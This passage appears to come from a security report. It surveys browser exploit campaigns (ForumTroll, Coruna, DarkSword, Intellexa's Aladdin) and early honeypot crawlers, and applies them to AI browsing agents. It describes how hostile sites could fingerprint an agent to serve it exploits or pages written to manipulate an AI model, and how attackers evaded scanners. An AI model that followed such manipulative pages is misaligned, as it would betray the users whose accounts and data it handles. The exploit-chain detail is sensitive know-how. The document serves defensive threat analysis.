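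The score of 0.82 for browser and device data measures how well the classifier could name the particular agent. Most of its errors came from confusing Atlas, Claude and Browser Use, which looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. No student's browser matched an agent's, but the students used their own computers and the agents used the researchers'. Wang and colleagues warn that matches could occur in practice. An agent working through an extension in a person's everyday browser would probably match that person almost completely, because they share a screen, fonts and time zone.

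Behavior is also of little use to an attack page that acts as soon as it loads. The classifier's accuracy leveled off about one minute after the visitor's first recorded action when it used both kinds of data, and after about three minutes with behavior alone. An agent that only has to summarize a page might never click or type, and a person who is reading might not either. Attackers who waited for enough evidence would lose some targets who closed the page first.

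### Agents that identify themselves

An attacker may not need to study an agent's behavior if the agent identifies itself. Manus, the only agent that Cloudflare's bot detection caught, is in Cloudflare's directory of known bots. Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably recognized Manus because it identified itself. Some agents can also sign their requests cryptographically through Web Bot Auth, which lets a website confirm who operates them. Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern do not use it.

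These systems help honest websites decide which bots to admit, but a hostile site could use the same information to hide its exploit from agents or show them a page written to manipulate an AI model.

Cloudflare also blocked some requests related to Claude and Comet, but these came from the providers' own servers. The agents ran on local computers and finished their tasks. Such server requests might also let an attacker notice an agent. If the attacker sent a personalized link to only one person, a visit from an AI company's server would show that an AI system had seen it.

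### Remote browsers and personal browsers

Whether an agent would have received the ForumTroll exploit depends largely on where its browser runs.

A remote browser, often headless, running on a provider's server would have been fairly easy to exclude. In about 97% of its runs, Manus reported a Linux computer with no installed fonts and a clock set to Coordinated Universal Time. ChatGPT Agent reported either Linux or a Mac, but always 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. Neither configuration looks much like an office computer at a Russian university. Many servers also lack a graphics processor, so the hash check might have failed unless the provider had set up WebGPU to run in software.

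If a remote browser on Linux had passed the test anyway, the attackers still could not have escaped the sandbox with CVE-2025-2783, which worked only on Windows. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviewed browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 and found that all of them relied on a particular operating system or type of hardware. But the missing first exploit might have worked on Linux and given the attackers control of the renderer.

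An agent in a user's own browser on Windows has much less protection. The browser would use the user's graphics processor and normally the user's internet connection, so it would probably have passed the validator. If the browser had the same flaws as Chrome in March 2025, the exploit would then have infected the user's computer, where LeetAgent could search for documents. This could have happened without the user seeing the email or the page.

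Such an agent could plausibly have received one of the invitations. The attackers sent the March emails to organizations' public addresses, according to Kaspersky's *APT ForumTroll targets political scientists* (2025), and an organization might well have an agent sort that mail. Looking up an event's program or filling in a registration form is also a typical task for an agent. An agent that handles mail as soon as it arrives would be more likely than a busy employee to open a short-lived link while the exploit was still there.

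## Coruna, DarkSword and Aladdin, exploits in websites and advertisements

BlueMoon and Operation ForumTroll both began with an email, so a recipient could have avoided the attack by ignoring the email. Other attackers in 2025 and 2026 put exploits where people were already browsing. They altered Ukrainian websites, including those of a court and a news agency, to attack iPhones that opened them. Intellexa, the company behind Predator, worked on a system called Aladdin that would infect phones through advertisements.

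Several unrelated groups obtained Coruna and DarkSword, two iPhone exploit kits delivered through websites. Early in 2025, a surveillance company's customer was using Coruna against specific people. By the end of the year, criminals were using it on scam websites against any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone.

### Coruna's 23 exploits

Coruna could attack iPhones running any version from iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023. It needed several sets of exploits to cover this range, because Apple fixes flaws and adds protections with each release. Google's *Coruna* (2026) reports 23 exploits in the kit, which form five complete chains. A script on the attack page checked whether the visitor's device was a real iPhone, identified its model and iOS version, and then loaded the matching exploits.

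Each chain began in WebKit, the engine that Safari uses to display web pages. An attacker on an iPhone also has to get past two protections that were not part of the Windows attacks. Pointer authentication adds a cryptographic signature to memory addresses so the processor can detect forged addresses. The Page Protection Layer helps prevent an attacker who already controls the kernel from running code without a valid signature.

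| Purpose | Number of exploits |
|---|---|
| Read and change memory in the renderer | 5 |
| Get past pointer authentication | 5 |
| Escape the browser sandbox | 2 |
| Gain control of the kernel, or obtain information needed to do so | 6 |
| Get past the Page Protection Layer | 5 |

Coruna did not work on an up-to-date iPhone. Apple had fixed the newest of the WebKit flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use. By contrast, updating Chrome would not have protected BlueMoon's first victims.

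### From chosen targets to any iPhone

In February 2025, Google captured parts of a Coruna exploit chain used in an operation by a surveillance company's customer. Google describes the operation as highly targeted but doesn't name the company or the customer.

That summer, the same code appeared on many Ukrainian websites. A group that Google calls UNC6353, and suspects of spying for Russia, had broken into sites for industrial equipment, retail tools, local services and online shopping. It turned them into watering holes by adding a hidden frame to their pages. The frame delivered the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one geographic area, who just had to open the site. Google worked with CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, to clean up the sites.

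In late 2025, Google found Coruna on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, run by UNC6691, a financially motivated group operating from China. One site imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and showed a pop-up urging visitors to come back on an Apple mobile device. When they did, in any country, the page added a hidden frame and delivered the kit. Visitors did not have to enter a password or deposit money for the exploit to run.

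The malware also suited theft better than surveillance. It looked for QR codes in stored images and searched the user's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and for the word sequences that restore a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone who has such a sequence can take the wallet's contents. Other modules stole data from 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. The modules' log messages were in Chinese and the exploits' comments were in native English, so different people probably wrote them.

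The kit's wide use led to its exposure. Google had recovered only some of the exploits from the first two operations. But on one of the scam sites, the criminals had installed a debugging version that left every exploit and its internal code name readable. Google also learned from this version that the developers had probably called the kit Coruna. A spy agency would normally try hard to avoid such a mistake because it may need the exploits again, but thieves who had obtained a kit of old exploits had less to lose.

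### Why Coruna stops in Lockdown Mode

Coruna stopped if the iPhone was in Lockdown Mode or the visitor was using a private browsing window. Lockdown Mode is an optional Apple setting for people who may face sophisticated attacks. It turns off or restricts some features, including certain complex web technologies.

Lockdown Mode stops the Coruna exploit kit, as MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026) states in its headline. The immediate reason is that Coruna's developers programmed it to stop when Lockdown Mode is on. Google does not say why they did so, but there are at least two plausible explanations.

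The exploits may not have worked in Lockdown Mode. Among other restrictions, it disables just-in-time compilation, which translates page scripts into machine code. BlueMoon exploited this process in Chrome, and many other browser exploits rely on mistakes in it. A failed attempt can crash the browser and leave a record, so the developers had good reason not to try the exploits on devices in that mode.

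They may also have wanted to avoid people who were likely to notice an attack. Someone who turns on Lockdown Mode already suspects that they are a target, and may have their phone examined by experts. This explanation fits private browsing better than the first, because a private window mainly limits what the browser remembers and what websites can track, and does not repair memory errors. Safari's private windows can also give websites less accurate information about the device, which might have interfered with Coruna's choice of exploit.

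In the comments on Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), a reader asked whether the attack would succeed if someone removed the check for Lockdown Mode. Criminals who modify a kit could remove its checks. Lockdown Mode would still protect the phone if the exploits depend on a feature it disables, but private browsing might offer no protection once the checks are gone. Google recommends Lockdown Mode for people who cannot update their iPhones, and does not recommend private browsing as a defense.

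### DarkSword on a court's website

After Google published its findings about Coruna in March 2026, the security company Lookout searched for other servers that UNC6353 might have used. Lookout's *Attackers Wielding DarkSword Threaten iOS Users* (2026) reports that the search led to a web address with a similar name and the same registration date as the one in the Coruna attacks. Two Ukrainian websites were loading a hidden frame from it. One belonged to News of Donbas, an independent news agency that covers the front line, and the other to the Seventh Administrative Court of Appeals in Vinnytsia. The court's website had also carried a Coruna frame earlier.

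The frame now delivered a different kit, DarkSword, to iPhones too new for Coruna. Lookout also found evidence of a possible infection at a Ukrainian food manufacturer on 12 February 2026.

Lookout calls such attacks almost zero-click because the victims may already visit the site regularly. Training people to spot suspicious links does not help, since the address is genuine. A lawyer looking up a hearing on the court's website would have had no warning. Restricting software to an approved list of websites would not help either if the list included the compromised site.

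DarkSword supported iOS 18.4 to 18.7 and exploited six flaws, according to Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). An attack on an iPhone needed only five of them, because two were alternatives for the first step.

The chain started in JavaScriptCore, Safari's JavaScript engine. On iOS versions before 18.6, DarkSword exploited a type confusion in the engine's compiler. On iOS 18.6 and 18.7, it exploited a flaw in how the engine reclaims unused memory. Either flaw let the attackers read and change the renderer's memory. To get past pointer authentication, they then exploited a flaw in the part of iOS that loads program code.

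Safari handles graphics in a separate process that has more privileges than the renderer but is still sandboxed. The attackers took over that process through a flaw in ANGLE, a graphics library developed by Google. From there, they used a flaw in the iOS kernel to take control of a media playback service with wider permissions. They then used that service to exploit a second kernel flaw, which let them read and change the kernel's memory. The second flaw was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous operations happens first.

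DarkSword's developers wrote every stage in JavaScript. They loaded a copy of Safari's JavaScript engine into the media service and ran the rest of the attack there. Because they never had to run unsigned machine code, they did not need exploits like the five that Coruna used against the Page Protection Layer.

According to Google, three of the six flaws were zero-days when DarkSword exploited them. The two kernel flaws were not, which suggests that a fully updated iPhone would have stopped the chain in the graphics process. Apple fixed the first JavaScriptCore flaw in iOS 18.6 and the second in iOS 18.7.3 and iOS 26.2. It fixed the last of the six flaws in iOS 26.3.

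### How DarkSword's operators chose their victims

Google first saw DarkSword in November 2025, when a group it calls UNC6748 used it against people in Saudi Arabia. Customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, later used it in Turkey and Malaysia. UNC6353 had been using it in Ukraine since at least December. All of these attackers built on the same basic code, but they ran different checks before sending the exploit.

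| Operator and country | Checks on the visitor's device |
|---|---|
| UNC6748, Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Has a touchscreen, and the page has not already attacked it in this browser tab |
| PARS Defense, Turkey, November 2025 | Version of iOS, to choose the right exploit |
| PARS Defense, Malaysia, January 2026 | No earlier attack in this tab, behaves in detail like Safari on an iPhone, and has no debugging tools open |
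| UNC6353, Ukraine, December 2025 to March 2026 | Version of iOS, to choose the right exploit |

UNC6748 set up a website that appeared to be connected with Snapchat. Its page left a marker in the browser's temporary storage. If the marker was already there, the site sent the visitor to another page instead of attacking, probably to avoid infecting the same person twice. Victims ended up on a real Snapchat website. If someone opened the link in Chrome on an iPhone, the page tried to reopen it in Safari, which Google takes to mean that the group had no exploit chain for Chrome.

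UNC6748 failed to match the exploit to each iPhone's iOS version. At one point its page sent every iPhone the exploit for iOS 18.6, and a later page sent every iPhone the one for iOS 18.7. Phones running other versions probably received an exploit that did not work on them. The group may have received an unfinished update from DarkSword's developers, or the other operators may have corrected the mistake themselves.

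The operation in Malaysia was the most selective. Its script checked that the browser had features of Safari on an iPhone, such as Apple Pay and certain visual effects, and lacked certain features of Chrome and Firefox. Some analysts examine suspicious pages in a desktop browser set to identify itself as an iPhone, but changing the browser's reported name is easier than reproducing every feature of the real device. Visitors who failed the checks were redirected to a legitimate website. In the earlier Turkish operation, PARS Defense also encrypted the exploits in transit to the phone, using a key exchange like ForumTroll's.

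UNC6353 was careless by comparison. It left the same marker in the browser but never checked for it, and its code contained a comment in Russian to set the marker in case something still needed it. The group apparently did not know what that part of the code was for. Its loader chose exploits by iOS version but supported only iOS 18.4 to 18.6. Other operators had already been attacking iOS 18.7 in November.

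None of these checks tested for human activity, such as scrolling or typing. A program controlling Safari on a real iPhone would probably have passed them. A crawler on a server would have had to imitate an iPhone closely to receive the exploit in Malaysia, and less closely in Saudi Arabia.

### Theft within minutes

The operators also installed different malware. UNC6748's malware could record audio and take screenshots, and PARS Defense's could send files and run new commands. UNC6353 used GHOSTBLADE, which collected what data it could find and then stopped running. Google thinks DarkSword's developers probably wrote GHOSTBLADE, because its code closely matches the kit's.

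GHOSTBLADE took text messages, WhatsApp and Telegram data, saved passwords, location history, health records, photos and data from cryptocurrency wallets. Lookout estimates that it finished within minutes. It then deleted the files it had created, which would have left less evidence on the phone than spyware that keeps running.

The interest in cryptocurrency is unusual for a spy group. Lookout suggests that UNC6353 may be a criminal group working for Russia, or a state group that has expanded into theft. But the cryptocurrency feature may have come with the kit, in which case it is better evidence of an earlier customer's aims than of UNC6353's.

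### The second-hand exploit market

It is unclear how Coruna passed from a surveillance company's customer to a suspected Russian spy group and then to Chinese criminals. Google thinks its movement points to an active market for second-hand exploits. iVerify, a mobile security company, had been tracking the kit independently. Its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) attributes Coruna to the United States and says that someone leaked or stole it and then resold it.

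Google's report does not name a government. The comments in native English are consistent with an American developer, but also with many others. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. That overlap is weak evidence of a common author, because other developers could have studied the flaws once they were known.

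Earlier attacks had also suggested that exploits were moving between customers. Between November 2023 and July 2024, attackers used Mongolian government websites as watering holes, first against iPhones and later against Chrome on Android. In *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, Lecigne (2024) suspected APT29, a group backed by the Russian state, of using the same exploits as the spyware companies Intellexa and NSO Group. Apple and Google had already fixed the flaws, so the attacks worked only on devices without the updates.

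Such a market makes economic sense. A government that wants to spy on one minister needs an exploit that works on that minister's phone, which may be fully updated. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* reports that brokers have offered up to $20 million for new exploits against the latest phones (Vögele, 2025). Once a fix is out, the exploit loses much of its value to that government, but a thief who attacks everyone who visits a website can still profit from it because some visitors will have old software. Sellers therefore have a reason to find new buyers as an exploit ages, and those buyers have a reason to attack many people.

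Lookout thinks UNC6353 may have had connections to exploit brokers such as the Russian company Operation Zero. It describes the group as well funded but not very skilled, since the group did not try to disguise DarkSword's code. Some of the surrounding software showed signs that an AI model had helped to write it. If so, a buyer with little experience of iPhone exploits could have used AI to adapt a purchased kit. But any AI-written parts may already have been in the kit when the group acquired it.

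Commercial suppliers have also become a larger source of new exploits. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to traditional state-sponsored espionage groups, for the first time since it began tracking them. An exploit developed for one agency may be available to several customers from the start.

DarkSword soon became available to people who had not paid for it. *DarkSword Malware* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a version leaked about a week after researchers publicly identified the kit, and that its use then widened. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reports that the leak was on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. iVerify (2026) estimated in March that up to 270 million devices were still running iOS 18.4 to 18.6.2. Those devices may have been vulnerable, but the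 number attacked is unknown.

DarkSword spread faster than Coruna. Google first saw it in November 2025, and by late March 2026 anyone could download a version. BlueMoon reached at least four groups within a week, but those groups still sent it to selected organizations. Once a kit is on GitHub, its developers can no longer control who uses it or which visitors it attacks.

### Exploits in altered network traffic

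An attacker can also deliver an exploit without owning or altering any website the victim visits. Amnesty International examined leaked Intellexa documents that describe two systems for doing this, Mars and Jupiter. Both need the cooperation of the target's mobile operator or internet provider. The spyware customer selects a target and waits for them to open an unencrypted website. Equipment on the network then inserts a link to the exploit, and the browser follows it automatically.

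HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, makes this much harder because it prevents the network from changing a page unnoticed. Most websites now use it. Jupiter extends the attack to HTTPS websites in the customer's own country, but only those for which the customer holds a valid certificate, the digital proof of a website's identity.

In 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented an attack of this kind on Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who had announced he would run for president. When he visited certain unencrypted websites over his Vodafone Egypt connection, equipment on the network redirected his phone to a page that tried to install Predator using iPhone zero-days. Ordinary browsing exposed him to the attack, even if he never opened a suspicious link.

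Attackers can redirect traffic without a browser exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group found evidence of a hijacked captive portal, the login page that a hotel or airport network shows before it grants access. Chrome checks for such a page by sending an unencrypted request to a fixed address, which an attacker on the network can intercept. Google reports that the attackers delivered malware disguised as an Adobe plugin update. This was not a one-click exploit, because they still had to persuade their targets that the update was genuine.

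Network injection does not spread as easily as Coruna did. Someone who buys a copied exploit kit can put it on a website the same day, but delivering it by network injection also requires access to the target's network. That favors governments, which can pressure internet providers in their own countries.

### Aladdin, delivery by advertisement

Advertisements can get around the limits of network injection because they appear on encrypted websites and can reach people in other countries. In December 2025, Inside Story, Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective published an investigation based on leaked Intellexa documents and training videos. Amnesty International helped verify the material and analyzed Aladdin, Intellexa's system for delivering Predator through advertisements.

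Aladdin uses the auctions through which websites sell advertising space. When someone opens a page with space for an ad, the website requests one from an advertising exchange, which invites bids from companies that represent advertisers. Each bid depends on what the advertiser knows about the visitor, such as their location, and the highest bidder's ad appears on the page. Vögele explains that an attacker has to recognize the target among the visitors and then win the auction.

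According to the leaked documents, Aladdin was designed to recognize targets by their public IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection to websites. A government customer can ask a mobile operator in its own country which address a person is using, then buy advertisements aimed at that address. This method is less precise than sending the target a personal link, because several people may share one address, for example on a home network.

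Intellexa claimed in its marketing material that viewing the advertisement was enough to infect the phone, without a click. The advertisement could appear on a trusted news website. Vögele, however, describes leaked documents from 2022 in which the target had to interact with a bait advertisement, such as a fake job offer for graphic designers or activists. Intellexa may have improved the system after 2022 or exaggerated in its marketing. If the target does have to click, Aladdin is a one-click attack whose link can appear on a trusted website.

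All of this describes what Intellexa planned or offered for sale. A July 2022 invoice for an "Aladin" proof of concept shows that someone requested payment for it, but not that the system worked. Based on its study of Predator's servers, Amnesty International believes that active installations supported Aladdin in 2024, but it does not identify anyone whom customers infected this way.

The best evidence of actual use comes from a December 2025 Google post, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Google reported that a few Intellexa customers had used malicious advertisements on other companies' platforms. The advertisements collected information about the people who saw them and redirected the intended targets to Intellexa's exploit servers. Google and its partners identified companies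 that Intellexa had created to enter the advertising business, and the partners closed those companies' accounts.

On the same day, Vögele wrote that he knew of no report of Aladdin's use in real attacks. This is compatible with Google's observation that Intellexa's customers used advertisements to deliver exploits. That observation does not show that they used the system in the leaked documents, or that any phone was infected just by displaying an advertisement. The information collected before the redirect may have been used to distinguish the target from others who saw the same advertisement.

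One-time links in encrypted messaging apps remained the main way to deliver Intellexa's exploits, according to Google. Amnesty expects delivery through advertisements to become more common as people grow more suspicious of links and true zero-click exploits become more expensive. It says several other spyware companies and some governments are developing similar systems.

Intellexa's advertisements, like its links, appear so far to have been aimed at individuals, but the advertising system would allow much wider targeting. An attacker with a leaked kit such as DarkSword could bid to show advertisements to every visitor with an old iPhone in a country, if the advertising companies did not detect the exploit.

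An AI agent's exposure to an advertisement aimed at one person would depend on where the agent's browser runs. A remote browser on a provider's server uses the provider's IP address, so an advertisement targeted at the user's home or phone connection would not normally reach it. An agent in the user's own browser shares the user's IP address, so it could receive the advertisement.

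## Automated browsers built to be attacked, from HoneyMonkey to Google's crawls

In 2005, researchers at Microsoft began using a system called HoneyMonkey to send automated browsers to dangerous web pages and find out which pages would infect them. Security researchers already used honeypots, computers set up to attract attacks, but most were servers that waited for an attacker to connect. Yi-Min Wang, whose group built HoneyMonkey, explained in CRN's *Microsoft's HoneyMonkeys Show Patching Windows Works* that its vulnerable computers visited websites instead. Google soon applied the same idea to billions of pages.

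### HoneyMonkey

*Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys* (Wang, Beck and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that opened a page in Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP and waited about two minutes without clicking anything. That browser had no sandbox like Chrome's, so a single flaw was often enough to install malware. Because the program never clicked to approve an installation, the researchers treated any program file that appeared outside the browser's own folders as a sign of an exploit. They also recorded new processes and changes to the registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

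This rule required no knowledge of the flaw behind an attack, so it could catch zero-days as well as old exploits. Antivirus programs of the time mostly looked for known malicious code, which attackers could disguise by scrambling their scripts.

Each browser ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. When the program detected an exploit, it saved its logs and alerted a controller on the real computer. The controller destroyed the infected virtual machine and started a clean one, which continued with the rest of the list.

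The first machines to visit a page had no security patches. To save time, each opened as many as ten pages at once, and if an exploit ran, the system retested the pages one by one to find which had triggered it. Other unpatched machines then followed the redirects from each attack page. Many of these pages contained no exploit, but attracted visitors with pornography or other popular content and sold the traffic to sites that carried out the attacks. Finally, machines with all or nearly all the latest patches kept revisiting the known attack pages. If a fully patched machine became infected, the exploit was a zero-day.

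The HoneyMonkey researchers began with 16,190 pages that they already suspected, and 207 of them (1.28%) attacked an unpatched computer. Following the redirects raised the total to 752 pages on 288 sites. The table shows how many of the 752 could infect each version of Windows XP in May and June 2005.

| Version of Windows XP | Pages that infected it |
|---|---|
| Service Pack 1, unpatched | 688 |
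| Service Pack 2, unpatched | 204 |
| Service Pack 2, patched to early 2005 | 17 |
| Service Pack 2, fully patched | 0 |

In early July, a patched machine caught an exploit for the first time, within two and a half hours of starting its scan. The page exploited a flaw in a Windows component called javaprxy.dll. The flaw was already public, but Microsoft had no patch and did not know whether anyone was exploiting it. Over the next five days, 26 of the 752 pages switched to the new exploit, and 25 of these sent their visitors to the same previously unknown site. Attackers who shared a supplier could therefore adopt a new exploit at almost the same time, much as several groups did with BlueMoon in 2026.

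The researchers also tested the million search results that people clicked on most. They found 710 attack pages, or 0.071%, including 11 among the top 10,000. Many offered song lyrics, wallpapers, video game cheats or celebrity news. An unpatched browser that opened 1,000 of the million pages at random would have had about an even chance of hitting at least one exploit.

### Google's crawls

Google already stored copies of most web pages for its search engine, so its researchers could search those copies for suspicious code and then use a vulnerable browser to open only the pages most likely to be malicious.

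*The Ghost In The Browser* (Provos, McNamee and colleagues, 2007) covers the first year of Google's crawls, which began in March 2006. Google narrowed several billion pages down to about 4.5 million and tested those in virtual machines. About 450,000 installed malware without the user's consent, and another 700,000 seemed malicious, but with less certainty. The 10% installation rate reflects how well Google chose the pages to test and is a poor measure of how common such pages were on the web as a whole.

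Attackers broke into web servers, used advertisements, posted code where visitors could add comments or other content, or controlled a third-party widget that the site's owner had added. One website had loaded a free visitor counter since 2002. In 2006, the counter began attacking everyone who opened the page, although the site's owner had changed nothing.

By 2008, Google had greatly enlarged the system. *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) describes software that scored about a billion stored pages a day for signs such as out-of-place frames and scrambled scripts, then sent about a million of them to virtual machines. For each page, the system loaded a clean copy of Windows, opened the page in an unpatched Internet Explorer and monitored the virtual machine for about two minutes. It labeled a page malicious only if the machine changed in suspicious ways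 and an antivirus program flagged something the browser had received. About 25,000 new pages met both conditions each day.

From January to October 2007, the system tested 66.5 million pages and found 3.4 million malicious ones, on about 182,000 sites. The true number of malicious pages was higher, because the initial scoring picked out only about 60% of them.

About 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one malicious page. A search could lead to an infection only if the user opened that page in a vulnerable browser. Among the million pages that appeared most often in search results, about 6,000 (0.6%) belonged to sites that Google had found to be malicious at some point.

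This is more than eight times the rate Microsoft found on popular pages, but the difference doesn't measure a change in how dangerous the web was. Google counted sites that had been malicious at any time during its study, and the two companies chose their popular pages differently. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) distinguishes studies of prevalence, which estimate how many sites have a problem, from studies of impact, which often concentrate on the most popular sites. Google's figure for searches comes closer to measuring impact, because it gives more weight to pages that many people might open.

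Advertisements delivered malware on only 2% of the malicious sites, but those sites accounted for 12% of the malicious search results, because advertisers prefer popular sites. One advertisement on a Dutch radio station's website passed visitors through advertising companies in Germany, the US and the Netherlands to an exploit site in Austria.

### How attackers evaded the scanners

HoneyMonkey's designers expected attackers to adapt. Attackers could avoid targeting the scanners' IP addresses, display a question that only a person would answer, check for signs of a virtual machine, or delay the exploit until the scanner had left. The designers pointed out that some of these tricks would also reduce the number of victims. For example, real visitors might close the page before a delayed exploit ran.

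By 2007, attack pages were already treating visitors differently depending on their browser. Kaspersky described one that read the name each browser reported and sent matching exploits to Internet Explorer or Firefox. Visitors with less common browsers instead received a page designed to trick them.

Some malicious servers recognized the addresses of Google's scanners and sent them harmless content, a practice called cloaking. In *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (2011), Rajab, Ballard and colleagues at Google measured evasion by counting the sites that Google could identify only because they loaded material from a server with a bad reputation. Google's virtual machines, simulated browser and antivirus programs had all found nothing on these sites. Such sites made up 7.21% of the total in 2007 and 2008, and 48.5% in 2010.

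To detect cloaking, Google also fetched pages from IP addresses that attackers did not know and compared the results. It had to limit these visits because attackers could have learned to recognize the new addresses too.

Other pages delivered malware only after a click. Google's virtual machines downloaded 40% more malware from 210,000 fake antivirus pages when programmed to click on them than when they only loaded them. These pages tricked people into installing programs and did not necessarily exploit the browser. But a browsing agent clicks as part of its normal work, so it could trigger attacks that a passive scanner would miss.

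Kapravelos, Cova and colleagues (2011), in *Escape from Monkey Island*, studied a more basic weakness. HoneyMonkey and similar systems detected the changes an attack made to the computer, not the exploit itself. An attacker who had just taken control of the browser therefore had a short time to look for monitoring software before making any detectable change. The attacker could also keep the malware entirely in the browser's memory, where it could steal passwords until the browser closed.

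The researchers tested four publicly available scanners of this kind against a known Internet Explorer exploit, and all four caught it. They then added eight evasion techniques, one at a time, and each scanner missed the exploit with six or seven of them. One technique took advantage of scanners that opened several pages at once by making a harmless page seem to be the source of the attack.

The researchers also ran one of the scanners, Capture-HPC, on 33,557 pages collected from spam, web crawls and user reports, and it flagged 644. Their own tool, Wepawet, which looked for malicious scripts, flagged 9,230, including 8,835 that Capture-HPC had classified as harmless. Evasion probably explains only some of the difference, since an exploit also fails if the test computer lacks the software it targets. Of the missed pages, 1,894 may have checked which website had sent the visitor, which would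 reveal a scanner that had opened the address directly. The researchers looked for the common methods of detecting a virtual machine and found none in the pages' code.

In one case, the malware restarted the virtual machine. Capture-HPC's control software treated the restart as a crash, restored a clean copy and lost the record of the infection.

ForumTroll's visitor check in 2025 had a similar purpose, but it tested the graphics processor instead of using a list of addresses.

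### The disposable machine

An attack that a scanner missed usually exposed little of value. The scanner's designers assumed that attackers would compromise the browser, and left out the patches to make this more likely. The virtual machine did not need anyone's email, passwords or documents, so an attacker who took it over gained little more than a few minutes' use of a bare copy of Windows.

An infected machine could still harm other computers. In Google's study, visiting a malicious page led to eight program downloads on average, and as many as 60. Some of these programs might have tried to send spam or attack other systems, so Google allowed its virtual machines to make only web connections and the address lookups these require.

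The timing of resets also matters. Google loaded a clean copy of Windows before every page, which removed any infection from the previous page, detected or not. HoneyMonkey replaced a virtual machine when it detected an exploit, so malware that avoided detection might have stayed on the machine while the browser opened other pages.

Both systems also relied on the virtual machine to contain the malware, so an attacker with an exploit for the virtual machine software might have reached the host computer. To catch attackers who avoided virtual machines, Microsoft's researchers developed a way to run HoneyMonkey directly on a physical computer and then restore the computer's memory and disk to a saved state. This would have removed the barrier between the malware and the hardware.

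A browsing agent cannot always work in such a machine. A scanner is finished once it has classified the page, but an agent that manages someone's email or buys a plane ticket needs access to accounts or payment details. Resetting the browser after every page would also sign the user out and empty the shopping cart.

An agent that only reads public pages could use a disposable browser with no accounts in it. The user would still rely on the agent's report, and an attacker who controlled the browser could change the text or screenshots that the AI model received. Malware could similarly tamper with the scanners' logs, so Kapravelos and colleagues recommended moving the monitoring software outside the virtual machine.

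### How common malicious pages are now

The rates from 2005 and 2007 are poor estimates of current rates because the scanners used unpatched browsers without modern sandboxes, and most of the exploits they encountered would not work against a current version of Chrome.

Google's public figures suggest that malicious pages have become a smaller part of ordinary browsing. Google's *Four Years of Web Malware* (2011) reports that Safe Browsing, the company's service that warns people about dangerous sites, displayed around 3 million malware warnings a day to more than 400 million users, or roughly one warning for every 130 users. Google also reports that in July 2012 a single campaign infected more than 106,000 sites with links to the Blackhole exploit kit, triggering warnings for more than 90 million users.

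Safe Browsing now covers about five billion devices. Google's more recent figure is still just over 3 million warnings a day, about one for every 1,700 devices, even though it includes phishing and other threats as well as malware. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because one person may use several devices. The improvement could also reflect changes in what Google detects, safer websites, or both.

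Google's *Safe Browsing site status* page says the company finds thousands of new unsafe sites every day, many of them legitimate sites that attackers have compromised. In 2013, Google was flagging up to 10,000 a day, according to eWeek's *Google Adds Malware, Phishing Data to Transparency Report*. Neither number shows how many sites contain browser exploits. Google stopped updating its malware charts in April 2020 and its weekly count of unsafe sites in February 2021, so its public data no longer includes a rate to compare with the older studies.

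Lists of dangerous sites also miss many of them. For *ReDence* (2026), researchers sent an automated Chrome browser to scam websites as soon as their own system detected them. Safe Browsing initially flagged only 16.3%, and the best of the four tools tested, Norton Safe Web, flagged 20.1%. These were scams that deceive people, and detection rates for exploit pages may differ. But exploit pages can be just as new when the first victims arrive. BlueMoon's users often set up their websites on the day of the attack, and ForumTroll sent each target a personal link that soon expired. Even a crawler that checks billions of pages would be unlikely to find such pages in time.

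## What a hostile page can reach inside an AI browser

In Chrome, an attacker who controls a renderer still has to escape the browser sandbox to reach the user's files, and site isolation blocks access to most data from other websites. An AI browser adds software that can open, read and click on those websites using the accounts the user is signed in to. An attacker who can send commands to that software may not need to escape the sandbox.

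### The parts of an agentic browser

The AI model behind a browsing agent usually runs on a company's servers. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents and found that seven worked only with a remote model, so the model's operator received the contents of the pages those agents read.

The part of an AI browser that runs on the user's computer is often a browser extension, or something built like one. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions that use an AI model to read pages or act on them, and found a common design.

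| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Task panel | Usually the extension's own process | Takes the user's request |
| Background script | The extension's own process | Sends the request and page content to the model, and carries out the model's decisions |
| Content script | The renderer of each web page | Reads the page and acts on it |
| Extension storage | On disk, behind the browser process | Often holds the chat history and the API key, a secret code that gives access to a paid model |

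The content script shares a renderer with a page that may be hostile, so Chrome lets it do little more than use the extension's storage and send messages to the background script through the browser process. Of the two browsers, BrowserOS is a version of Chromium with such an extension built in. Vibe runs its agent in the browser process and a helper process, but also separates the agent from web pages.

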